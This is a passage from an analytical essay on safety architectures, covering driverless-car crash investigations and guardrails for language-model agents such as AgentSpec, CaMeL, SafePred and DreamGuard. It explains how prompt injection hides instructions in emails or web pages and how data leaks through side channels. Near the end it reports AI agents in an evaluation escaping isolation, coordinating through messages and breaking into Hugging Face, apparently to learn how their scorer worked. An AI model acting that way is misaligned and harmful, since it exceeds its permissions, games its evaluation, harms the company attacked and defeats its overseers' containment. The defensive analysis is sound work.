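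The proof depends on the assumed braking limits. If the front car can brake at no more than 10 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 48 m. With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would need 68 m, as if every car ahead were already standing still, and traffic couldn't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these limits, because the limits determine how much risk and delay the public accepts.

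The rule also depends on accurate perception. Suppose the front car is driving at 15 m/s, but perception estimates 20 m/s. At its true speed, the front car can stop in 14 m, so the true minimum gap is about 54 m. With the wrong estimate, a gap of 45 m passes the check. If the front car then brakes as hard as the rule assumes and the rear car responds as slowly and gently as the rule permits, they collide at about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h). The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because the speed used in the check was wrong.

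A chance constraint could account for small errors. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, planning for the slowest 1% of possible speeds would raise the minimum to about 49 m, which still wouldn't cover an error of 5 m/s.

Mobileye's answer is to use at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. The company's target is one fatality in a billion hours of driving. If each subsystem makes a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 32,000, two independent subsystems will both make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A team could support that rate for each subsystem with about 95,000 hours of recordings, which is close to the 100,000 hours that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider sufficient. But both subsystems could fail in the same conditions, such as fog, just as an agent and its checker can fail together.

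### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's test car approached at about 44 mph (20 m/s) with a human operator in the driver's seat. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Type | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
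| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
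| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The failure began in perception, which never classified the woman as a pedestrian. This error alone need not have been fatal, because the software could still have predicted her path from her steady movement towards the car's lane. But it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's type changed, and without past positions, the prediction component treated her as stationary. When the type briefly stayed the same, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there usually would. The planning component therefore detected no conflict until 1.5 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 m away, and moderate braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in about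 50 m.

The safety check then made the crash worse by delaying braking. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the system waited one second before any emergency braking, to verify the hazard or let the operator take over. It didn't alert her when this second began. After the pause, the system braked hard only if braking within Uber's limit of 7 m/s² could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of that second would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph, if the brakes had acted at once.

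Two backups could still have helped. One was the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its own system was driving. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The other backup was the operator, who looked down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB names her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

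The accident supports the claim that people can inspect and repair a decomposed agent. The log showed how the software classified the pedestrian and what path it predicted for her at each moment, so investigators could identify the rule that discarded her tracking history. Uber changed that rule. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

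However, tests of separate parts could easily have missed the problem. Detecting a person 5.6 seconds ahead would have passed a test of whether perception detects people in time, and prediction would have passed a test that used stable object types. To find the problem, the engineers would have had to test prediction with the kind of unstable types that perception produced.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

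On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering firm Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM.

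Exponent found that the taxi had accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the crash, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman interprets the same data less favourably. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the other car were consistent with a collision. But no part of the system compared those paths to check for collisions between other road users, so the taxi took no precaution.

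After the first collision, the system tracked the pedestrian only intermittently. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her, and braking at that moment would have avoided her. The system sent its braking command about half a second later, when it detected that the space ahead was occupied, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

The taxi then made its worst error by wrongly identifying a side impact, even though she had hit the front bumper and a front wheel had run over her. The taxi's body hid much of her from its lidar, and the system relied on tracking from just before the impact to judge the type of collision. The taxi was designed to pull over after a side impact, so it started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could assess the situation. A location error also contributed, because the taxi failed to identify that it was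 already in the lane next to the kerb, as Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains.

The taxi reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. It stopped only because the system detected a wheel slipping, and otherwise might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

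Exponent found no hardware or software faults. The pull-over was a fallback meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that this term only means a stable stop, which needn't have the lowest risk. The fallback was dangerous because the system chose it using a wrong state estimate. Using a belief, which assigns probabilities to the possible states, would have been safer. Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane. The taxi should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 0.1%. The taxi had just hit something and lost track of a pedestrian, so any reasonable estimate of that chance would have been higher.

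The logs were also less useful than they could have been, because regulators can learn from a decomposed agent's records only if the company shares them. According to Cruise's statement, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it suspended the company's driverless permits partly because Cruise hadn't disclosed the dragging in a meeting the next morning.

### Learned driving with a separate check

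People wrote most of the rules in these two cars, choosing the object types, the goals for each type and the response to each kind of collision. Newer systems learn much more of this from data. End-to-end systems go furthest, using one network to turn sensor readings into a driving plan. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents a research example called EMMA, which takes camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent motion, and outputs the points the car should drive through next.

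Such a network wouldn't need to classify Herzberg before reacting to her, so it could avoid that failure. But like any single policy, it would leave engineers little to inspect after an accident.

Waymo, whose driverless taxis have covered by far the most publicly documented miles, combines the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the design:

1. One encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings for fast reactions. A second, slower model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear.
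2. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car.
3. These parts exchange learned embeddings (vectors much like latent states), and an error at the end of the chain can adjust all of them in training.
4. The model also outputs structured information, such as objects and the layout of the road.
5. A separate validation layer in the car checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

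The embeddings let the planner use details that an object list would omit, and the structured outputs are readable by engineers and the validation layer. Joint training could distort the object list, as it did the delivery robot's speed, unless engineers also train the list against labelled objects. Even an accurate list may not explain the car's behaviour, because the planner could act on information in the embeddings that isn't on the list.

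It is unclear how independent the validation layer is. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it independent and says it tests trajectories against traffic law and hard physical limits. The same post describes the layer as AI-based, so it isn't just a set of fixed formulas like RSS. According to the 2025 post, the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals to locate pedestrians, the decoder and the layer could miss the same person. In Tempe, a check that relied on Uber's predicted paths would have approved the car's plan until the last two seconds.

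Waymo's driver, its simulator and its "Critic", the software that reviews driving for mistakes, all come from the same underlying model. A gap in that model's training data could affect all three. Waymo adds expert human judgement before each deployment, and real journeys can expose errors that the three share.

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software keeps the two approaches further apart by running an end-to-end system alongside a safety-certified one with its own perception and planning. The end-to-end system uses Alpamayo, a model that reasons about video from the car's cameras and proposes actions. The first version released to researchers has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs both systems, which NVIDIA says provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

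This design is stronger in theory because a conventional system with its own perception can catch an object that the learned system misses. It also shows that engineers can check what the learned driver does without decomposing it, since even an end-to-end network outputs a trajectory that another system can test. However, the conventional system may have the weaknesses of older systems, such as recognizing only fixed object types, and the two systems could still share sensors.

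The developer also has to decide what the car does when the two systems disagree. If the check always overrides the learned driver, its false alarms will cause sudden braking. For a fleet that drives 3 million miles a week, one false alarm every 10,000 miles would mean 300 unnecessary emergency manoeuvres a week. Uber introduced its one-second pause to avoid this kind of problem. Neither company's description includes how often its check overrides the learned driver, or how often those overrides are mistaken.

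Waymo argues that end-to-end systems without such a check are too risky. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car can't simply try again. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it comes from a company whose competitors increasingly rely on end-to-end systems.

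### What the crash rates can show

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation independent of Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026). The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

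Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its human benchmark and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, or about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to a summary by Human Progress.

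Estimates of the safety benefit depend on the method. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries. The two figures cover different types of crashes and different periods, and Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the streets its cars use most. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the lower figure. It also notes that the IIHS study leaves out dangers that don't end in a collision, such as passing school buses or blocking emergency vehicles.

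Even so, Waymo's cars did better in both comparisons, and reporting differences alone seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for injuries. The comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers where Waymo operates.

Comparisons between Waymo's cars and human drivers don't show how much of any difference in safety is due to the architecture. The cars differ from human drivers in many other ways. They are never drunk or tired, they have lidar and radar, they use detailed maps, and they carry passengers only where the company has decided the cars are ready. An end-to-end system with the same sensors, maps and restrictions might do better or worse.

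IIHS couldn't compare crash rates between companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving those of Zoox, another robotaxi company, but nobody outside those companies can turn the counts into rates. A comparison would help, though it couldn't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of sensors, cities and company culture.

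The most informative experiment would compare the same car with and without its validation layer. Running it on the road would be dangerous and very slow. If removing the layer doubled Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes, each version would have to drive about 2 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo could instead run both versions in its simulator, where it already drives tens of billions of miles. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one driving system may not do so for another, because the second may behave in ways that confuse real drivers but not simulated ones.

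## Language-model agents with separate predictors and guardrails

A driverless car's safety check works with distances and speeds. Agents built around language models act by running code, sending messages and clicking buttons, so their guardrails have to judge actions described in text. The parts of a decomposed agent still have counterparts:

| Part | Driverless car | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
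| State estimate | List of tracked objects | The context, which holds the instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier actions |
| Planner | Trajectory planner | A language model that proposes the next action |
| World model | Forecast of other road users' paths | A second model that describes what the action would lead to |
| Task objective | A quick and comfortable journey | The user's request |
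| Guardrail | Minimum distance to other objects | Permissions and rules on what the agent may do |

In the simplest agents, one language model estimates the state, predicts outcomes, pursues the objective and enforces the guardrails, which makes the agent a single policy. Researchers have tried moving the prediction, the enforcement or both into separate components.

A language-model agent's context serves as its state estimate, and it is unusually exposed to manipulation. A misleading camera image can make a robot misjudge where a person is, but it can't give the robot a new task. A web page can both mislead a language model and give it a new task, because the model receives its instructions and observations as one stream of text. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the agent will read.

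### Rules that check each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing rules that constrain agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to transfer $100 to Bob. The trigger is any transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The assistant can therefore send the money without asking if Bob is the user's son, but must ask first if it has picked a new colleague with the same name.

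A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action such as slowing a vehicle, or prompt the language model to reconsider. Stopping the agent is a hard constraint, but prompting the model to reconsider is much weaker because it leaves the decision with the component the rule was meant to check.

AgentSpec evaluates its rules in ordinary program code, so they add little delay. Checking the rules' conditions took about 3 milliseconds on coding tasks that lasted 25 seconds on average. In a simulated home, an agent without rules carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also kept a simulated car within the law in all eight driving scenarios.

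In the coding tests, the researchers gave an agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs in response. The rules flagged 333 of them, and the researchers let 58 of those run after deciding that they were harmless. In two of the 25 risk categories, the agent hadn't written the flawed code the instructions asked for, so there was nothing to flag. In the other 23 categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs overall, but only 3 of 25 in the category for side channels, which are indirect ways of leaking information.

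These results show that people can write effective rules for hazards they know about. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the perfect score in the simulated home doesn't show how well the rules would work on a hazard nobody had described. Their second experiment is a better test of that. They showed OpenAI's o1 model a tenth of the household cases, had it write rules, and tested those rules on the rest. About 96% of the actions the rules stopped were unsafe, but the rules stopped only 71% of the unsafe actions. One rule wrongly allowed the robot to heat a kettle full of wine. Another banned all pouring, which would prevent the robot from watering a houseplant.

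The hand-written rule on pouring is better designed. It lists what the robot may pour liquid into and forbids pouring into anything else. This one rule blocked 96 hazardous cases, and it would also protect objects its designer never thought of. With such an allowlist, however, the robot refuses harmless actions until somebody adds them.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

AgentSpec checks an action after the agent has chosen it. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also limits what can influence the choice. As Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, explain, it uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan. A quarantined model handles untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice:

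1. The privileged model writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns those two values.
3. The software labels both values as coming from an email.
4. Before the payment, a policy written in ordinary code checks whether values with that label may go into a payment.

A hidden instruction in the invoice to forward the user's inbox has no effect, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The attacker could still replace the account number, so the final check is necessary. The policy might, for example, allow payments only to accounts the user has saved.

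This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Tallam and Miller cite tests in which filters that look for known patterns blocked fewer than 30% of new attacks, since attackers can rephrase them. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools while facing prompt injections. Debenedetti and colleagues describe these tasks as solved with provable security, meaning a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. A revised version of their paper reports 77%, against 84% for an undefended agent.

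CaMeL's most important assumption is that the user's request is trustworthy. If someone tricks an employee into pasting a malicious prompt, the attacker's words go directly to the privileged model. It also doesn't inspect the text it shows to people, so a summary could repeat a hidden instruction that the reader then follows. Information can also leak through side channels. For example, if a program requests a web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who counts the requests learns the number.

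Using two models also takes time. Tallam and Miller, who work at the security company SentinelAI, estimate that an agent examining ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They propose relaxing the checks for actions that can do little harm. The agent could read a calendar freely, would need a quick confirmation to move the user's own files, and would go through the full checks before sending an email or a payment. Fewer confirmations would also improve security, because people who see too many start approving them without reading. The proposal is sensible, but they don't measure how many more tasks CaMeL would complete with it.

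### Predicting what an action leads to

An action can satisfy every rule now and cause damage later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that upgrades the computer's own copy of the Python programming language to get a software project running. The project runs, but other services that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A guardrail that examined only the current screen would probably approve the upgrade as routine.

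SafePred adds a world model to the guardrail:

1. A language model turns written safety documents into a list of policies.
2. For each proposed action, a language model that serves as the world model receives the screen's contents, the task, the current plan, the latest steps and the policies. It describes the next screen and the action's likely effect on the rest of the task, such as an obstacle that nobody can undo.
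3. The same model lists the policies that this outcome would violate, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. The agent chooses among the actions whose score is low enough. If there are none, it receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes new actions.

The world model describes long-term effects in a single step because chained predictions accumulate errors, but this gives the guardrail less to check. A robot's predicted path includes a distance at every step, whereas a prediction such as "may create an irreversible obstacle" doesn't specify when or how that would happen.

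Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on the OS-Harm and WASP benchmarks. On WASP, task performance was up to 21.4% better than with guardrails that judge only the current action. They also trained a small model on 1,500 predictions from larger models, and its safety was comparable to that of the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The training examples came from OS-Harm, which may partly explain the small model's results on that benchmark.

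Consulting a large language model before every action is slow, so *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small latent world model instead. A frozen language model turns the text of each step into a vector, and a recurrent network combines these vectors into a latent state and predicts the next state. DreamGuard uses this prediction to estimate the immediate hazard and the risk that has built up over the task. Risk can build up through steps that each look routine. For example, an agent might publish a confidential file by finding it, moving it to a shared folder and then creating a public link.

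Training teaches the network to give high build-up scores to the steps just before a hazard and lower ones to earlier steps. DreamGuard keeps a long-running average and a recent average of these scores, and combines them with the immediate hazard:

$$S = 1 - (1 - w_1 p_{\text{now}})(1 - w_2 p_{\text{long}})(1 - w_3 p_{\text{recent}})$$

Here the $p$ terms are the three scores and the $w$ terms are weights. If all the weights are 1 and the scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, then $S$ is 0.84, so several moderate warnings can combine into a strong one. DreamGuard pauses the agent when $S$ is too high and blocks the action when the immediate hazard alone is high.

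The team sets the pause threshold by conformal prediction, using the highest value of $S$ in each of a set of safe runs. The target therefore limits the share of safe tasks that trigger a false alarm at any step, as long as new tasks resemble those in the safe runs.

Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on a single benchmark, SafetyDrift. They then tested it on three others, with SafePred for comparison:

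| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught, DreamGuard | Safe runs interrupted, DreamGuard | Unsafe runs caught, SafePred | Safe runs interrupted, SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard did much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks, and on AgentDojo it interrupted almost eight times as many safe runs as on SafetyDrift. Even the SafetyDrift figures are uncertain, because all the rates in that row are multiples of 1/27, which suggests a very small test set. Catching 26 of 27 unsafe runs is compatible with a true detection rate of only 81%.

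SafePred's scores here are hard to reconcile with the 97.6% its developers reported. The different measures probably explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues scored the behaviour of the whole agent, which can avoid harm without the guardrail's help, while Lin's team counted how often the guardrail raised an alarm. Researchers also tend to tune their own system more carefully than a competitor's. A developer would have to test either guardrail on the agent's actual tasks to know how well it works.

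DreamGuard's clearest advantage is speed. It took about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took at least 7 seconds. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of the agent's usefulness. That was the best balance of any guardrail in the test, but the safety rate would still be far too low for an agent that can make irreversible payments.

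### Whether predictions change what the agent does

A guardrail can predict a danger correctly and still fail to make the agent safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three settings:

- With no prediction, the agent relies on its own reasoning.
- With advice, the agent may ask a world model about an action and may ignore the answer.
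- With a gate, the world model assesses every eligible action, and software blocks the risky ones and asks the agent for an alternative.

The experiments used four language models, each serving as both the agent and the world model, in two environments. In HarnessAudit, the agent does digital office tasks with limits on which tools, files and information it may use. The safety score falls from 100 as the agent breaks these limits, and the completion score gives credit for partly finished work. In IS-Bench, the agent does household tasks in a simulator.

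| Model | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The gate made all four models safer on these tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It lowered task completion by several points for GLM and GPT, and every model used many more tokens with it. The average digital task used about 850,000 tokens with the gate, 6.3 times the roughly 135,000 used without it. Household tasks used about 3.2 times as many tokens with the gate.

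Advice made two of the models less safe. Qwen's decline is probably not chance, because its score also fell by 5 to 6 points with Gemini or DeepSeek as the world model. The gate doesn't necessarily work better when a different model checks the actions. Qwen gained 8.3 points when it checked its own actions, but only 2.7 with Gemini and 3.7 with DeepSeek.

The household results are weaker. The gate raised the share of tasks the agent finished with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but lowered it slightly for Qwen and GPT and by 7 percentage points for GLM. Some of these changes may be noise. In the advice setting, GPT never consulted the world model on household tasks, yet its share fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. Predictions can't have caused that fall, so the smaller changes for Qwen and GPT with the gate are weak evidence that the gate had any effect on them.

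The records show why advice so rarely helped. On digital tasks, the agents asked for a prediction in only 25% to 47% of runs. When they did, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20%. Some agents also treated a favourable forecast as permission. In one run, an agent asked the world model about filing a compliance report it had prepared. The model predicted no violation, and the agent filed the report unchanged and broke an access rule.

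The forecasts were also often poor. Zhao and colleagues tested seven world models on recorded runs and found that models with high overall accuracy often had low recall for risky actions. Several models missed many more risks beyond the first step.

### Safety scores earned by inaction

To find out whether the content of a prediction matters, the same team altered the gate's feedback on the digital tasks. With Qwen, the results were:

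| Feedback from the gate | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score, so Qwen didn't need to understand the danger to behave more safely. The prediction could still have helped, because the gate kept using the world model's original verdict to stop risky actions. The test also removed the risk score, the policy information and the suggested actions. With no hint about what was wrong, the agent may have struggled to find an acceptable alternative, which would explain why it completed less.

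Inverting the prediction also reversed the verdict, so the gate blocked actions that the world model predicted to be safe and allowed those it predicted to be dangerous. This produced the highest safety score in the table, probably because most actions in an office task are harmless and the inverted gate therefore stopped most of the work. For example, an agent that is blocked from opening a customer's file cannot leak it. With Gemini, inverted predictions gave a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7.

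A safety score that counts only violations therefore rewards an agent for doing nothing. Reporting the completion rate as well helps, but a guardrail that blocks a fifth of the work and seems to raise the safety score by a few points can still mislead a developer. A better measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes without any violation, as in the household tests. It would also be useful to compare the guardrail with a gate that blocks the same share of actions at random. If the random gate improved safety just as much, the predictions would have contributed nothing.

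In the sandbox condition, the gate tried each action in a copy of the environment and reported what actually happened, which helps separate the effect of bad predictions from that of using predictions badly. Qwen was no safer than with ordinary predictions, partly because each trial covers one action and the agent can still break a limit later. But Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and it completed slightly more tasks. Better predictions would therefore help some agents but wouldn't be enough for others.

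The world model can also rate the same hazard differently on a second attempt. In one household run, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check. A written rule against pouring next to a live power strip would have blocked the action both times.

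### The case for enforcement outside the model

Consistency is one reason to enforce limits with ordinary code outside the language model. External code also works when a company can't retrain the model it uses, and a prompt injection that changes the model's behaviour doesn't change the code. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single guardrail can be enough, because the information it needs becomes available at different times.

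In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water where necessary and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting.

| Layer | When it checks | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | Whether the plan fits the request, the rules and ethical limits | Rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours |
| Operational | After the robot has estimated the state of the world | Whether the robot is certified to act in these conditions | Blocks room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
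| Functional | While the robot moves | Speed, force and distance | Stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract. If its assumption is true, it guarantees a property with a certain probability, and that property is what the next layer assumes. The probability that the whole run is safe is then:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O \mid U} \times p_{F \mid O,U}$$

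where $p_U$ is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds, $p_{O \mid U}$ the probability that the operational layer's guarantee holds if the user layer's does, and $p_{F \mid O,U}$ the probability for the functional layer if both others hold. With values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the result is 0.941, so about one run in 17 would be unsafe even though each layer looks reliable. A stronger layer can't make up for a weaker one, because each covers different hazards.

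If a team knows only how often each layer succeeds on its own, it can add the three probabilities and subtract 2 to get a lower bound on the chance that all three succeed. Bensalem and colleagues also give a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together. That formula is wrong as written because it doesn't subtract the chance that all three fail together. If each layer fails in 1% of runs and they always fail together, the formula gives 100%, while the true figure is 99%.

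Measuring these probabilities is harder. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so the usual statistics for independent cases don't apply, and the team has to measure everything again after changing the language model. The paper lists this as an open problem. Its evidence that current guardrails fall short is indirect. None of 16 agents scored above 60% on the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark, and they did worse on actions than on the content of their answers, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove its argument.

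The claim that three layers are necessary is most convincing for robots. An agent that only handles email has no speed or force to limit, so it is less clear what its third layer would check. A designer could also write one program that makes all three checks at the right times. In the paper's terms, this program would have three layers inside one component, so the claim is partly a matter of definition. The point about timing is still useful for software agents. A plan to share a document may be acceptable when the user approves it but not an hour later, after someone has added confidential figures.

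Critics of external rules can reply that nobody can anticipate every harmful action. Bensalem and colleagues themselves describe the possible failures of such agents as too open-ended to list in advance. The gaps in the rules that o1 wrote are a small example. Tallam and Miller give a more worrying one, in which a sandbox that allows an agent to send email can't stop a plausible email that contains confidential data.

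This objection is strong against lists of forbidden actions but weaker against permissions. An agent without access to email can't leak a file by email, even if nobody anticipated that leak. But restricting permissions makes the agent less useful, and a user who wants help with email has to grant access to it. The system then needs some way to judge individual actions. A predictive guardrail or a probability estimate like Scientist AI's could do this, provided it can only add refusals and never override a rule.

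### A boundary that failed

Permissions help only if the software enforces them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

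LeCun blamed the sandboxes when he spoke to Forlini. He saw the incident as an engineering failure that competent containment would have prevented. The opposing view is that the agents' behavior suggests the problem lay more in what training had taught them to pursue, since hundreds of them targeted a real company's systems to learn about a score.

The two readings are compatible, because an escape requires both a gap and an agent that looks for one. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a gap. The chance that at least one finds it is 70%, and if the agents can exchange messages, that agent can tell the rest. LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have helped. But more capable agents will find smaller gaps, so a developer who relies on containment alone has to improve it as fast as the agents improve.

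The three-layer design would not have covered the messages between the agents, because it certifies one agent at a time. Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a layer that would trace every instruction passed between agents back to a person with the authority to give it.
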